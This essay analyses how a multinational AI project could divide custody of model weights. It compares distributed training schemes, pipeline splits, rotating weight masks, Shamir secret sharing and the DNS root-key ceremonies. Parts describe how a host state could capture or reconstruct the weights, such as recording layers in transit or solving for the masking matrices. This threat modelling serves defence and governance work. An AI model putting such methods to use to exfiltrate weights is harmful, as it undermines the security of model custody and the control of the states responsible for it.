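Data parallelism with infrequent exchanges is probably the cheapest way to spread a training run over several countries. It needs only ordinary network lines, and the sites can use different chips and work at different speeds. *Bandwidth-Aware and Cost-Efficient Pipeline Parallel Scheduling in Geo-Distributed LLM Training* (2026) cites a comparison in which dividing the layers between regions gave shorter training times than plain data parallelism. But that advantage comes from sending less data, and DiLoCo also removes most of the traffic.

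Every host has a complete model throughout the run. In the Google design, each learner keeps both the weights and the optimizer's data, and regularly saves them as a checkpoint. When a learner returns after a long absence, another learner sends it a copy of everything it needs to resume. This prevents a failure at one site from destroying the model, but it also gives a full working copy to any site that rejoins.

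If A seized its site, its copy would be nearly up to date. With 24 fragments and 69-second rounds, no part of it would be more than about half an hour behind the shared version.

The copy also saves A time. With a fifth of the chips, A would need 500 days to repeat a 100-day run from nothing. If it seizes its site on day 50, it can finish the second half in 250 days, and if it waits until day 90, it needs only 50. If A seizes its site after day 27, the others have less than the year that the standard of 1946 requires. A host that wanted the model would probably cooperate fully until the run was nearly finished, then seize its site.

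The other members, B, C, D and E, would also have the model, along with four-fifths of the chips, so they could finish the last ten days of training in about twelve and a half days. Because every site holds a full copy, a fire or a cut cable would not destroy the model, and no host could shut the others out of it. After a split, though, each side could develop its own version.

Low-communication training matters even if the project keeps all its chips together. Forethought's eight smaller founders would need 200 days to repeat a 100-day run if their scattered sites worked as efficiently as a single site. DiLoCo suggests they could come close. If Epoch AI's estimate of the efficiency loss is right, they would need about 300 days. The same methods would help A, B and C if those three decided to continue without D and E.

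The synchronizer also holds a full copy of the weights, so its location matters. If it were in A and A cut the cables, the official run could continue there with A's learner alone, since K is 1. The others could keep training their own copies and set up a new synchronizer, which needs only ordinary processors. Setting K to 3 would not guarantee that three members have to agree before training continues, because A could change K in its own copy of the program or train without a synchronizer.

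Full copies also make the model harder to switch off. Kryś and colleagues point out that governments can intervene at the specialised clusters that run models at scale, and worry that a network with no central control could remove this option. The joint project's clusters would still be easy to find, but if one host government wanted to keep its copy running, the other four could stop only their own.

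In the last stage of training, developers have the model attempt tasks and reinforce the attempts that succeed. This stage is even easier to spread over several sites than earlier training, because a site can generate attempts with a copy of the model that is a few updates old. Epoch AI describes a run in which more than 800 machines did so. If the project uses all its sites for this stage, every host gets the later versions of the model as well. The project could instead use only one site, but that site's host would then have the best model while the others had an unfinished one.

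*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) lists "sovereign AI" among the attractions of Decoupled DiLoCo, because countries can contribute computing power without sending sensitive data through a central facility. The training text does stay in the country that holds it, but every participant receives the weights learned from it.

### Slices that every site puts back together

Fully sharded data parallelism is a way to save memory in which each participant stores only a slice of the model, so it looks like a remedy. In ordinary data parallelism, every group of chips keeps a full copy of the weights, gradients and optimizer data, which wastes space when there are many groups. *ZeRO* (2019), which introduced the idea, describes a model with 7.5 billion weights that takes up 120 gigabytes on every chip, or 1.9 gigabytes on each when divided among 64 chips.

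Suppose the five-member project did this between countries. Each site would store 200 billion of the trillion weights, with the matching fifth of the optimizer's data. *SimpleFSDP* (2024) sets out what happens in each round:

- Before computing a layer, each participant collects the missing weights of that layer from the others. It does the computation and discards what it collected.
- After the last layer, it works back through the model to find the gradients, and collects and discards each layer's weights again.
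- The participants average their gradients, and each keeps the part for its own slice and updates that slice.

Each site therefore handles the entire model in every round, one layer at a time. *Sampling Parallelism for Fast and Efficient Bayesian Learning* (2026) describes the method as model-parallel in storage and data-parallel in computation. The computation matters more for custody, because ordinary chips need the collected weights in readable form and nothing forces the host to discard them. A could save each layer as it arrived and have the whole model after a single round, about 69 seconds in the example, while the other members saw only normal traffic.

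The division makes some difference if A acts on impulse, because cutting the cables without having recorded anything would leave it with only its own fifth and perhaps a few layers still in memory, which is not a working model. But A only has to start recording a minute or two before the seizure, and a government planning to take over a data centre would probably do so.

The other four would be worse off than if each had a full copy. They would lack A's slice and the optimizer's data for it, so without backups they could neither run the model nor resume training. A design that seems to make the members depend on each other could therefore leave the one that prepared for a break with the whole model and the rest with four-fifths of it. Backups in other countries would solve this, but they would also put each slice in more places.

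Full sharding is also a poor fit for long distances. *ZeRO* calculates that it raises traffic to 1.5 times that of ordinary data parallelism. *Scaling Large Language Model Training on Frontier with Low-Bandwidth Partitioning* (2025) finds it inefficient on systems with low bandwidth. And the sites can't train alone for 500 rounds, as they do in DiLoCo, because none can compute even one round without the others' weights.

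Engineers can keep the memory saving without the long-distance traffic by dividing the model among the chips within each site and keeping a full copy at each site. *SS-HSDP* (2026) describes the general method, hybrid sharding, in which several groups of chips each hold a full set of slices. If each group is a national site, every country again has a complete model. A treaty that required only that the weights be "sharded" would permit this. To prevent it, the treaty would have to say that no single country may hold all the slices or receive them all during training.

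## Training and running a model when each site holds only a part

A treaty that forbids any country to hold or receive all the weights still permits pipeline parallelism, in which each site stores a block of consecutive layers, computes those layers, and passes only the results to the next site. If the five-member project's trillion-weight model has 60 layers, A could hold layers 1 to 12, B 13 to 24, and so on up to E, which would hold 49 to 60. Each block has about 200 billion weights and takes up 0.4 terabytes.

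### Sending activations instead of weights

In each training round, A runs the text through its twelve layers and sends B the activations, the intermediate numbers that one layer passes to the next. B runs these through its own layers and sends the results to C. The process continues to E, which predicts each next token and measures the error. E then calculates how to adjust its own weights and sends D a gradient, which measures how each number D sent affects the error. D uses this to adjust its own weights and sends a similar gradient to C, and so on back to A.

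If the whole batch went through at once, four sites would be idle while the fifth worked. Engineers therefore divide the batch into microbatches, so that site A can start on the second microbatch while site B works on the first. With m microbatches and five sites, each site is idle for about 4/(m + 4) of the round because the pipeline has to fill and empty. With 80 microbatches, that is less than 5%.

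The traffic depends on the number of tokens and on the width of the model, meaning how many numbers represent each token between layers. Suppose the width is 16,384 and each number takes 2 bytes. For each token, about 33 kilobytes then go forward across every border, and a gradient of the same size comes back. With a batch of 60 million tokens, about 2 terabytes cross each border in each direction per round. (The largest batch for the Chinese model DeepSeek v3 was 63 million tokens, according to Epoch AI.) Those 2 terabytes are about as much as each line carries when sites with full copies exchange the gradients of a trillion-weight model. With the batch of 134 million tokens used earlier, the traffic is 4.4 terabytes in each direction.

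The sites can spread this traffic over the whole round, whereas sites that exchange gradients mostly do so in a burst at the end. To train on 17 trillion tokens in 100 days, the project must process about 2 million tokens a second, whatever its batch size. Each border therefore needs about 520 gigabits per second in each direction. The transatlantic cable MAREA could carry nearly 400 times as much. Decoupled DiLoCo, with a full copy of the model at every site, would need only about 10 gigabits per second. Dividing the layers gives members better custody but requires about fifty times the bandwidth.

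Compression could remove most of this difference, but *ResBM* (2026) calls compressing activations fundamentally harder than compressing the gradients that full copies exchange. *Learned Subspace Compression for Communication-Efficient Pipeline Parallelism* (2026) explains that an error at one border passes through all the later layers and then back through the gradients. In *Subspace Networks* (2025), Ramasinghe, Ajanthan and colleagues found a way to compress without introducing this error. They work at Pluralis, a company that develops training over the internet.

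Their method first subtracts from the activations a part that depends only on each token and its position, which every site can look up for itself. It also restricts some of the weights so that the remainder, X, always lies in a small number of directions. If the model has width d and the d × k matrix U lists k such directions, then

X = XUUᵀ

A site therefore sends XU, which has k numbers per token, and the next site multiplies by Uᵀ to get X back exactly. If k is a hundredth of d, the traffic falls by a factor of 100. Ramasinghe and colleagues trained a model of 8 billion weights with its layers split over four regions connected by the internet, and it learned as well as with data-centre connections. At that rate of compression, the five-member project would need only about 5 gigabits per second per border. But its model is 125 times as large, and the restriction on the weights may do more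 harm at that size.

### Speed when people use the model

Distance between the sites matters little in training, since they have other microbatches to work on while they wait. It matters much more when the model answers a question, because the model needs each token to predict the next one, and every token has to pass through all five sites first.

A signal takes about 5 microseconds to travel a kilometre of fibre. If the loop from A through the other sites and back is 20,000 km long, each token takes at least 100 milliseconds, so one conversation gets at most about 10 tokens a second. That is seven or eight English words a second, faster than most people read. But a model that writes 10,000 tokens of reasoning before it answers would need at least 17 minutes. Five sites on one continent, with a loop of 4,000 km, could produce up to 50 tokens a second.

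The project could speed this up by having a small model propose the next few tokens and the large model check all of them in one trip round the loop. If each trip confirmed three tokens, the limit would rise from 10 to 30 tokens a second. The sites can also serve many users at once, since each site can work on other conversations while one is elsewhere in the loop. With 100,000 conversations at 10 tokens a second each, the project would produce a million tokens a second and send about 260 gigabits per second across each border.

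The delay would cause the most trouble in the last stage of training, when the model attempts long tasks, because an attempt of 100,000 tokens would take nearly three hours. Engineers would have a good reason to ask for a complete copy of the model at one site, and the members would have to refuse even a temporary one. The hosts at the two ends of the pipeline have an advantage over the others. A receives the users' text in readable form and E produces the answers, so each could read or block what it handles.

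### Meta's tests between buildings

*ScaleAcross Explorer* (Li, Golden and colleagues, 2026), a paper by researchers at Meta and Harvard, tests when dividing a model's layers between buildings is faster than dividing the data. Since Llama 4, Meta has trained models on more than 100,000 chips across several buildings, dividing the data between buildings (data parallelism) and the layers within each building (pipelining).

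In the tests, the team reduced the capacity of the links between two groups of chips, down to a sixteenth of what the chips could send. At this tightest setting, data parallelism was 28% faster for a dense model of 17 billion weights, which uses all its weights for every token. Pipelining was 49% faster for a mixture-of-experts model of 40 billion weights. Each layer of such a model contains many alternative sets of weights, called experts (128 in this test), and sends each token to only a few.

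Data parallelism has to send data for every weight, including the weights of all the experts, while pipelining sends data for every token, so adding experts does not add to its traffic. When the team cut the batch size by more than half, pipelining became faster than data parallelism for the dense model too.

Kimi K2 and many other very large models are mixtures of experts, so the second result is probably the better guide for a joint project. But Li and colleagues considered only methods that leave the training mathematically unchanged, which excludes DiLoCo. If speed were the only concern, DiLoCo would probably still be the better choice. The main reason to choose pipelining is to split custody of the weights.

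The tests also don't cover transoceanic distances. The team timed messages over up to 500 km of spooled fibre, but it did not train a model at that distance. For training, it simulated delays of up to 1,000 microseconds in most cases and 2,000 in one, equivalent to 400 km of fibre. A 6,000 km route across the Atlantic would have a delay of 30,000 microseconds.

Lost data may be a bigger problem than delay. In the simulations, raising the delay from 50 to 1,000 microseconds made a pipelined round about 10% longer. When the network also lost 0.02% of its packets, the round took nearly twice as long, because each site had to wait while its neighbour sent the missing data again. Data parallelism took 1.3 times as long under the same conditions.

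A joint project would also have to give up Meta's common practice of dealing layers out in turn. With two sites, the first would hold layers 1, 3 and 5 and the second layers 2, 4 and 6. This keeps the chips busier, but it sends the activations back and forth many times. If the five-member project dealt out its 60 layers one by one, each token would go round the 20,000 km loop twelve times, which would take 1.2 seconds.

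### After a seizure, nobody can run the model

If A seizes its site, it has a fifth of the chips, layers 1 to 12 and the optimizer data for those layers, but it can't run the model. Recording traffic beforehand wouldn't give it the missing weights, because the other sites never send theirs, whereas they would under fully sharded data parallelism.

But B, C, D and E can't run the model either, and training stops. The seizure leaves nobody ahead, which meets the 1946 standard, but only because everyone has lost the model. Each host can threaten the others with this loss.

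Spare copies of the blocks would solve this problem, but they increase how much of the model each host can take. If the members want any three of the five to be able to continue, they can divide the model into ten blocks, one for each pair of members, and give each block to the three members outside that pair. Any two members then lack one block, but any three have all ten. But each member holds six of the ten blocks. Keeping five blocks and storing each one at two neighbouring sites needs less storage.

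| Arrangement | Share of the weights each member holds | Fewest members who can run the model | Losses the project can always survive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five blocks, each at one site | 20% | 5 | None |
| Five blocks, each at two sites | 40% | 3 | Any one member |
| Ten blocks, each at three sites | 60% | 3 | Any two members |
| Full copy at every site | 100% | 1 | Any four members |

These shares apply if the hosts hold the spares in readable form. If the members could encrypt the spares, a host would gain only the block it normally works with.

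### Blocks that stop fitting together

A might try to collect the missing blocks before it acts. Its spies could copy B's block in March and C's in June. The weights no longer change once training is over, so blocks copied months apart would still fit together.

Long, Hewa Koneputugodage and colleagues (2026), in *Unextractable Protocol Models*, propose a defence. They also work at Pluralis. In their method, neighbouring sites keep changing their weights in ways that cancel out. Let V be the last weight matrix in A's block and U the first in B's, so that the activations pass through V and then U. A picks a random invertible matrix T, sends it to B, and the two sites replace their matrices with

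V′ = VT and U′ = T⁻¹U

The model works as before, since V′U′ = VTT⁻¹U = VU. Both sites then delete T. Some time later they do the same with a new matrix S:

V″ = VTS and U″ = S⁻¹T⁻¹U

The product is still VU. But a thief who copied A's block after the first change and B's after the second has

V′U″ = VTS⁻¹T⁻¹U

which is a different matrix, and the thief needs S to repair it. The same thing happens with single numbers. Start with 3 and 4, whose product is 12. With T = 2 they become 6 and 2, and with S = 5 they become 30 and 0.4. Each pair still multiplies to 12, but the 6 from the first change and the 0.4 from the second give 2.4.

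In a real model, the matrices have thousands of rows and columns, so guessing S is hopeless. Most language models also add each layer's input to its output, so every block depends on the changes at both of its borders. A thief therefore needs copies of all the blocks from almost the same moment.

The method added little overhead in the published tests. Making a change every 30 seconds while running a Llama model with a billion weights increased latency by 3%, traffic by 0.1% and memory use by 10%. In training, it added 1.6% to the time. After 10,000 changes, the model's predictions were almost the same, provided that each site also kept a high-precision copy of its weights. Long and colleagues had to use the Muon optimizer because Adam stores squared gradients, which lack the signs needed to convert them after each change.

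The team also tested a thief who has every layer, but from different times. The stitched model began no better than one with random weights. Retraining it to a perplexity of 20 took at least 60% of the compute needed to train from scratch, and reaching 17 (lower is better) took at least 80%.

### Testing the method against a member state

Long and colleagues designed the method for a network of volunteers who earn money by lending their machines. They assume that the network assigns blocks at random and that an attacker controls at most about 1% of the machines. A member state would control a far larger share. In such a network with five blocks and one copy of each, a state with a fifth of the machines would have a 96% chance, by the paper's formula, of seeing every block at nearly the same moment within an hour. A joint project would therefore have to fix which block each site holds.

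With fixed blocks, the method mainly defends against theft spread over time. It does not protect against hosts who collude, because blocks they copy at an agreed moment fit together. It would also be weaker against a patient state than against a volunteer.

The sites are supposed to delete the matrices, but a host can secretly keep them. B shares a border with A and with C, and D shares one with C and with E. If B and D both kept every matrix they had used, they could convert stolen copies of the other three blocks, whatever their dates, so that all five fitted together.

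A state could also find a missing matrix by sending the same text through the model twice. If X₁ and X₂ are the activations that a thief recorded at one border on two occasions, and M is the combined change between them, then

X₂ = X₁M

and the thief can solve for M if the text was long and varied enough. Long and colleagues consider this impractical, because an attacker in a large network can't expect the same input to arrive twice. But a member state is entitled to use the model. It could submit the same document in March and June while its spies recorded the activations. At a width of 16,384, the document would need at least 16,384 tokens, or about 12,000 English words.

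The 60% figure may not carry over to a joint project either. In the test, the blocks were single layers, so the stitched model had mismatches throughout. A model divided among five countries would have only four mismatched borders, with twelve matching layers in each block. The four missing matrices contain about a billion numbers, a thousandth of the model's weights. Finding them could take far less than 60% of the original compute, but the published results don't show how much less.

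The compute an attack needs would not deter a government as it would a volunteer. Long and colleagues think an attack is very likely out of reach if it takes more than a tenth of the original compute. With a fifth of the project's chips, A could supply a tenth of the compute for a 100-day run in 50 days. If the attack took 60% of the original compute, A would need 300 days, still less than the year the consultants of 1946 wanted.

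Long and colleagues concede that their method also prevents people from inspecting or disabling the weights, and that it could help someone run a harmful model without fear of a takedown. They suggest that participants jointly monitor the model's behaviour instead. In a joint project, relying on such monitoring would leave members with little protection against a host that had secretly altered its own layers. The members could agree to pause the method's changes to the weights during an inspection, with inspectors at all five sites, but bringing the blocks together would create the complete copy that the design is meant to prevent.

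All these results come from simulations on single machines with models of up to about 1.5 billion weights. Long and colleagues did not test the method between real sites, where an attacker might learn more from timing and other side effects.

### What one block is worth

If A can't get the other blocks, it can try to train replacements. Long and colleagues describe this attack, in which the thief keeps the captured weights fixed and trains the rest, but did not measure what it would cost. Their experiment gave the thief every layer, so it doesn't directly show what a fifth of a frontier model is worth.

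The closest practical experience comes from making models smaller. Engineers sometimes remove layers from a trained model and briefly retrain the rest, and the model can recover much of its ability. This suggests that a model missing a few layers still has some value. But the engineers have the whole model when they choose which layers to remove, and they usually keep most of the layers. A would have only one block in five and would have to replace the other four.

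The table gives a rough idea of the stakes for a training run that takes 100 days on all the project's chips. It assumes that the compute needed is proportional to the share of the model that is missing.

| Who rebuilds the model | Share of the weights they hold | Days to train from scratch | Days if the saving is proportional |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, with one block | 20% | 500 | 400 |
| A, with one spare block | 40% | 500 | 300 |
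| A, with six blocks of ten | 60% | 500 | 200 |
| B, C, D and E together, without spares | 80% | 125 | 25 |

A would still need more than a year with one block but less with spare blocks, so under this assumption readable spares would make the project fail the test of 1946. The other four could recover in under a month because they have most of the chips and most of the weights.

The four might do even better if B had kept the activations it received from A whenever the model ran, along with the text that produced them. They could then train twelve new layers to turn the same text into the same activations. The activations for a billion tokens would take up about 33 terabytes, which a data centre could easily store. A could try something similar with the model's answers, but it would have to replace 48 layers instead of 12.

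This would make A's seizure less damaging, but it would also weaken A's veto. The model is meant to run only if all five members take part, but four of them might be able to cut off the fifth and replace its layers within weeks. A small member that agreed to the project because it would hold an essential block may not hold one for long.

Before they sign a treaty, the members could test this by training a model of a few billion weights, removing one block in five, and measuring how much compute each side needs to get a working model back. The result might not hold for a model with a trillion weights, but it would be better than the proportional guess in the table.

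## Secret shares of the stored weights

A site in a pipeline has to hold its block of layers in readable form to compute with them. When the model is only in storage, the members can divide it so that none of them holds any readable part. They can do this with secret sharing, which turns a secret into n shares so that any t of them can be used to recover it and fewer than t reveal nothing about it.

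*How to Share a Secret* (Shamir, 1979) starts with a puzzle in which eleven scientists want to lock their documents in a cabinet that any six of them, but no fewer, can open. With ordinary padlocks, they would need 462 locks, and each scientist would carry 252 keys. The pipeline with ten blocks works on the same logic. Under Shamir's scheme, each holder needs only one number.

### How three of five recover a secret

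Two points determine a straight line, three points determine a parabola, and in general t points determine a curve whose highest power of x is t − 1. To require three holders to recover the secret, a dealer chooses a parabola whose value at x = 0 is the secret, gives each holder one point on it, and destroys the parabola.

The dealer keeps only remainders after division by a prime number larger than the secret. Take the prime 17 and the secret 13. The dealer picks two more numbers at random, here 10 and 2, which gives

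q(x) = 13 + 10x + 2x²

| Member | x | q(x) | Share (remainder after division by 17) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 25 | 8 |
| B | 2 | 41 | 7 |
| C | 3 | 61 | 10 |
| D | 4 | 85 | 0 |
| E | 5 | 113 | 11 |

For A, B and C, the formula that recovers the secret is

q(0) = 3 × q(1) − 3 × q(2) + q(3) = 24 − 21 + 10 = 13

Other trios use different multipliers. C, D and E multiply their shares by 10, −15 and 6, and get 100 − 0 + 66 = 166, which also leaves a remainder of 13.

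If only A and B cooperate, the same formula reduces to 24 − 21 plus C's share, so the secret is 3 plus C's share. But C's share could be any of the 17 numbers from 0 to 16, so the secret is equally likely to be any of them. A and B know no more about the secret than an outsider does, and a faster computer wouldn't help them. By contrast, two members of a five-site pipeline together hold 40% of the weights.

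### Sharing the weights or sharing a key

The members could apply this scheme to the weights by cutting the file into short pieces and splitting each piece into secret shares. Each member's share would then be about as large as the original file. The five-member project's model takes up 2 terabytes, so the five shares would take up 10 terabytes in total.

Or they could encrypt the file with an ordinary cipher and split only the key, which is typically 32 bytes long, into secret shares. Each site would store the same encrypted file and a 32-byte share.

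Sharing the weights protects better against theft than sharing only their encryption key. A thief would need 2 terabytes from each of three countries, and no future advance in code-breaking would let the thief manage with fewer shares. If the members share only the key, the thief needs one encrypted file, which can be stolen from any site, and three numbers short enough to write on slips of paper. But a key is far easier to handle, because the members can keep their shares offline in safes and replace them in seconds. A project would probably choose to share the key, with a separate key for each checkpoint so that one leaked key doesn't decrypt them all. Forethought's plan to give each founder a part could mean either method.

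Whoever creates the key could keep a copy. To avoid this, each of the five members can pick a random number and deal shares of it to everyone. Each member then adds up the five shares it has received. These totals are shares of the key, which is the sum of the five random numbers and which no member has seen.

The members still have to encrypt the weights. Secret sharing protects the weights only from a host that never had them, so it comes too late if every site trained with a full copy. It fits best with pipeline training, where each site can encrypt its own block.

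### Checking shares

A dealer might give one member a false share, by mistake or to exclude that member. The member would find out only when a recovery failed, and could not prove whose fault it was. Verifiable secret sharing lets the member check its share when it arrives.

The dealer publishes a disguised version of each number in the formula. In the example, this can be the remainder when 8 to the power of the number is divided by 103. (8 and 103 suit the example because 8 to the power 17 leaves 1.) For 13, 10 and 2, the published values are 30, 93 and 64. A's share is 8, the remainder when 13 + 10 + 2 is divided by 17. A checks it by confirming that 8 to the power 8 and 30 × 93 × 64 leave the same remainder after division by 103. Both leave 61. If the dealer had given A a 9 instead, A would have got 76 and could have complained at once. The other members make a similar check with higher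 powers of 93 and 64.

With numbers this small, anyone could work back from 30 to 13 by trying all 17 powers. Real systems use numbers so large that nobody knows a practical way to work backwards.

The check shows that the shares are consistent with one another, but not that the key they encode decrypts the weights. A dealer could distribute valid shares of the wrong key. Testing the key on the weights would detect this, but the machine running the test would briefly hold the whole key.

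### Renewing and reissuing shares

A spy service might steal A's share one year and B's the next. Shamir suggests changing the shares often without changing the secret, by dealing points on a new curve that has the same value at x = 0. In the example, the members could add 4x + 5x² to the old formula. The new shares are 0, 1, 16, 11 and 3, and A, B and C still recover 0 − 3 + 16 = 13. But a thief with the old shares of A and B and the new share of C gets 24 − 21 + 16 = 19, which leaves 2 instead of 13. If the members renew the shares every month, a thief has to steal shares from three countries within the same month. Constantly changing the weights at the borders of a pipeline similarly protects a model in use.

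Renewal also lets members join and leave. A sixth member, F, could receive the point at x = 6, which is 9, without changing anyone else's share. A thief would then have six places to steal the three necessary shares from, so the members might want to raise the threshold to four.

If E leaves, the other four can renew their shares and give E nothing. E's old share, 11, then works only with other old shares. Shamir counts a departing holder's share as deleted only when even that holder can't access it, and no government could prove that to another. The other members' old shares matter more, because if two of the four secretly kept theirs, they and E could still recover the key. At least three of the four must therefore erase their old shares. Old shares must also be erased if the members raise the threshold from three to four, because any three members who kept theirs could still open the file.

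E may also keep its copy of the encrypted file. Renewal doesn't change the key, so E could open that copy if the key ever leaked. The remaining members can encrypt their own copies and all later models with a new key, but the old key will still open E's copy.

### Six of nine founders

Under Forethought's six-of-nine threshold, any four founders can block the other five. Of the 84 groups of six that could open the weights, 28 leave out the United States.

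Under the voting rules, the United States has 52% of the votes and can veto any major decision, including when to deploy a model or release its weights, because everyone else together falls short of two-thirds. Yet six other founders, who together would have about 11% of the votes on average, could open the weights without it. They would need an encrypted copy and some chips, which the sites outside the United States could supply.

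This may be compatible with the plan, since the lock is there to guard against American defection, but American negotiators would probably object. One remedy is to give some holders more shares than others. Shamir describes a company in which the president has three shares, each vice-president two and each executive one, and any three shares are enough to sign a cheque.

Among the nine founders, the United States could hold four shares and the others one each, with a threshold of nine shares. The other eight founders would have only eight shares together, so they could not open the weights without the United States. The United States would need five other founders to reach nine, so opening the weights would still take six.

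This would let the United States keep the model locked for ever against the wishes of all eight partners. If it seized the data centres on its territory after the model had been legitimately opened there, it would have a readable model while the others couldn't open their encrypted copies, and the plan would fail the 1946 test. A thief who broke into the American store would get four of the nine shares at once.

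Allocating shares in proportion to votes would be worse. The United States has 52 of the founders' 67 percentage points, or 78%, so it could open the weights alone if the threshold were two-thirds of the founders' shares. If the threshold were two-thirds of all votes and only founders held shares, all nine would have to agree, so New Zealand alone could block the others. Requiring any six founders to agree is better for the eight smaller ones, but the United States would probably ask for the four shares as a condition of joining.

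### Theft against loss

A higher threshold makes theft harder but accidental loss more likely. Suppose each of the five sites has a 10% chance, over the life of the project, of a breach that exposes its share, and a separate 10% chance of losing that share to a fire, an attack or a mistake. The table assumes that the risks at each site are independent of those at the others.

| Sites needed to recover the model | Chance that a thief can recover it | Chance that the members can't |
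|---|---|---|
| 1 of 5 (full copies) | 41% | 0.001% |
| 2 of 5 | 8.1% | 0.05% |
| 3 of 5 | 0.9% | 0.9% |
| 4 of 5 | 0.05% | 8.1% |
| 5 of 5 | 0.001% | 41% |

With full copies, a thief needs only one breach, and the chance of at least one is 1 − 0.9⁵, or 41%. With a threshold of three, the thief needs three breaches, and the chance falls to 0.9%. If all five shares are necessary, the members lose the model whenever any site loses its share, which also has a 41% chance. A threshold of three reduces that chance to 0.9%. Shamir recommends n = 2t − 1, where n is the number of shares and t is the threshold. This gives three of five, because the scheme then survives the loss of almost half the shares while a thief still needs more than half. Under the same assumptions, Forethought's six of nine has a 0.006% chance of theft and a 0.8% chance of loss.

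These odds apply to an outsider. A member that tries to steal the weights already has its own share, so in the three-of-five scheme A needs only two of the other four. The chance that it can get at least two of them is about 5%, six times the outsider's chance. A may also have allies that will give it their shares.

### When one weakness opens several sites

The five sites would not be fully independent. They would probably run the same software and buy their secure hardware from the same few suppliers, so a single flaw could open all of them. Suppose each site still has a 10% chance of a breach, but half of this risk comes from a flaw they share. The chance that a thief gets three shares then rises from 0.9% to 5.1%. Adding more sites or raising the threshold would barely reduce the shared half of the risk.

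AI Frontiers describes how a well-funded state could look for such flaws. The state's logistics staff might tamper with hardware before delivery while its hackers probe the network and its spies recruit employees. AI systems that can carry out intrusions would weaken independence further, since an attacker could run the same operation against all five sites at once.

The members could use different software and suppliers at each site. With secret shares, this variety usually helps, because a flaw in one system exposes only one share. It can do harm if every site has a full copy, because each new system is another way to reach the whole model. Even with secret shares, the members would have to maintain and inspect five different systems.

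The sites would also differ in security. In 2024, RAND proposed five security levels for model weights. As AI Frontiers summarises them, level 1 stops hobby hackers, while level 5 has to stop the best espionage organisations, which may have more than 1,000 staff and spend years on one operation. If the five sites were at levels 2, 3, 4, 5 and 5 and each held a full copy, a thief would only have to beat the site at level 2. If three shares were needed to rebuild the weights, the thief would also have to beat the sites at levels 3 and 4. The third-weakest site would then determine how safe the model is, so money spent on the two strongest sites would be largely wasted until that site improved.

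Level 5 is probably easier to reach for a share of a key than for a model in use, because the share can stay offline in a safe for months. The RAND report's lead author, Sella Nevo, told AI Frontiers that there was no reliable way to connect a system to the internet and be sure nobody could extract its weights.

### The internet's root key

The root key of the Domain Name System, a much smaller secret, has had this kind of protection since 2010. The system turns website names into the numeric addresses that computers use. Computers check that its answers are genuine through a chain of digital signatures that leads up to this single key, so someone who misused the key could make false answers look genuine. The Internet Assigned Numbers Authority (IANA) manages the key for ICANN, a Californian non-profit that coordinates internet names.

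APNIC's *Signing the root in public* (2025), a witness's account, describes how the key is kept inside hardware security modules, tamper-resistant devices that never connect to a network and can destroy the key if someone interferes with them. Staff switch them on only at formal ceremonies, where people from outside the organisation watch and take part.

IANA's *Root Zone KSK Operator Key Management Policy* (2025) requires three of seven "crypto officers" to be present for as long as a module is on. The backups of the root key are encrypted, and another seven people hold shares of the decryption key, any five of which are enough to rebuild it. Nobody in either group may be affiliated with ICANN, with IANA's operating company or with Verisign, the company that maintains the root zone. Each share-holder must prove once a year that they still have their share. A joint AI project would need a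 similar check, because a member could lose its share without the others knowing, which would leave them with a smaller margin than they thought.

The system has worked well by its own standards. IANA (2026) reports that the root key has passed sixteen consecutive audits without an exception. On 11 October 2026, IANA switched to a new root key, the second change since 2010. According to JPRS's *ICANNが新KSKへの切り替え完了と、今後の予定を発表* (2026), a notice from Japan's domain registry, ICANN said the change had gone as planned, though it was still assessing reports of some affected systems.

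The root key has also had trouble with shared dependencies. Wessels and Arends (2026) report in *The 2024-2026 Root Zone KSK Rollover* that the COVID-19 pandemic stopped in-person ceremonies in 2021, so participants had to attend remotely. In 2023, IANA generated a new root key but had to retire it because the manufacturer was about to stop supporting the modules that held it. IANA moved to another supplier and generated the key again. Each problem affected every site at the same time, though neither destroyed the key.

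The arrangement looks weakest against its host country, the United States. IANA held its April 2026 ceremony in Culpeper, Virginia (IANA's *Root KSK Ceremony 61* (2026)), and its August ceremony in El Segundo, California (IANA's *Root KSK Ceremony 62* (2026)). Those are the only two sites. ICANN's *IANA Naming Function Contract* (2016) requires all primary operations and systems to stay in the United States.

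George Michaelson, who takes part in the Culpeper ceremonies, objected to this in April 2025. He praised the staff but wrote that the wider community had had to accept a decision made in different times, with no process for reviewing it. ICANN's *Second IANA Naming Function Review* (2025) prints his comment and the review team's reply that the matter was out of scope and would go to ICANN's board.

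The crypto officers come from outside, but they could not physically stop an American seizure, because IANA requires each site to store everything needed to switch on its modules. The officers' smartcards stay in safe deposit boxes on the site, and the officers take home only the keys to the boxes. Every card has the same PIN, which is printed in the policy. IANA's *Root Zone KSK Operator Disaster Recovery and Business Contingency Procedure* (2025) allows staff to drill the boxes open, on camera, if the officers can't attend and a deadline is near. This is a sensible precaution against a pandemic, but a government that had seized the building could also drill the boxes open, so the three-of-seven rule binds only people who follow the procedure.

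A joint AI project could avoid this weakness if members kept their shares at home and never stored enough of them on one host's territory to reach the threshold. An emergency might then leave the model locked.

Theft or loss would also do more harm to a joint AI project than to the internet. If the United States took the internet's root key, other countries could publish a new one and configure their computers to stop trusting the old one. IANA has emergency procedures for generating a replacement. The members of an AI project can't revoke a stolen model, and replacing a lost one takes another training run.

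### What happens when the members open the model

A security module can sign with the root key without releasing it. Nevo told AI Frontiers that, after decades of trial and error, experts know a key can be used to sign or decrypt 100 million times without anyone being able to extract it. Such a module is far too small to run a model with a trillion weights. It could store the key to the encrypted weights, but it would have to release either the key or the decrypted weights to a data centre before anyone could use the model.

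Shamir imagined a cheque-signing machine that accepts any three executives' cards, rebuilds the company's signature key, signs, and then destroys the key. The machine stores no secrets between cheques, so nobody has to guard it. A government would want to use the model all day, for months, so the rebuilt weights would be in the machine almost permanently.

Suppose A, B and C agree to open the model at A's site. The machine that rebuilt the key can erase it a minute later, but by then A's chips hold all the weights in readable form. A can copy them and use that model without needing B's or C's shares again.

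## Computing on encrypted or secret-shared weights

The members could avoid that moment by never assembling the weights. In secure multi-party computation, each site holds shares of the weights and computes on them to produce a share of the answer. With homomorphic encryption, a site computes on encrypted weights, and the members decrypt only the answer. Both methods already work on language models. In *Optimizing Privacy-Preserving Primitives to Support LLM-Scale Applications*, Jandali, Zhang and colleagues (2025) identify the obstacle as the computation and communication these methods add at scale.

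### Adding and multiplying shares

A common scheme splits each weight into three random-looking numbers that add up to it, and gives each of three parties two of those numbers. For example, if the parties keep only the last two digits of every result, a weight of 7 can be split into 30, 50 and 27, which add up to 107, and an input of 5 can be split into 61, 12 and 32, which add up to 105.

| Party | Its shares of the weight 7 | Its shares of the input 5 |
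|---|---|---|
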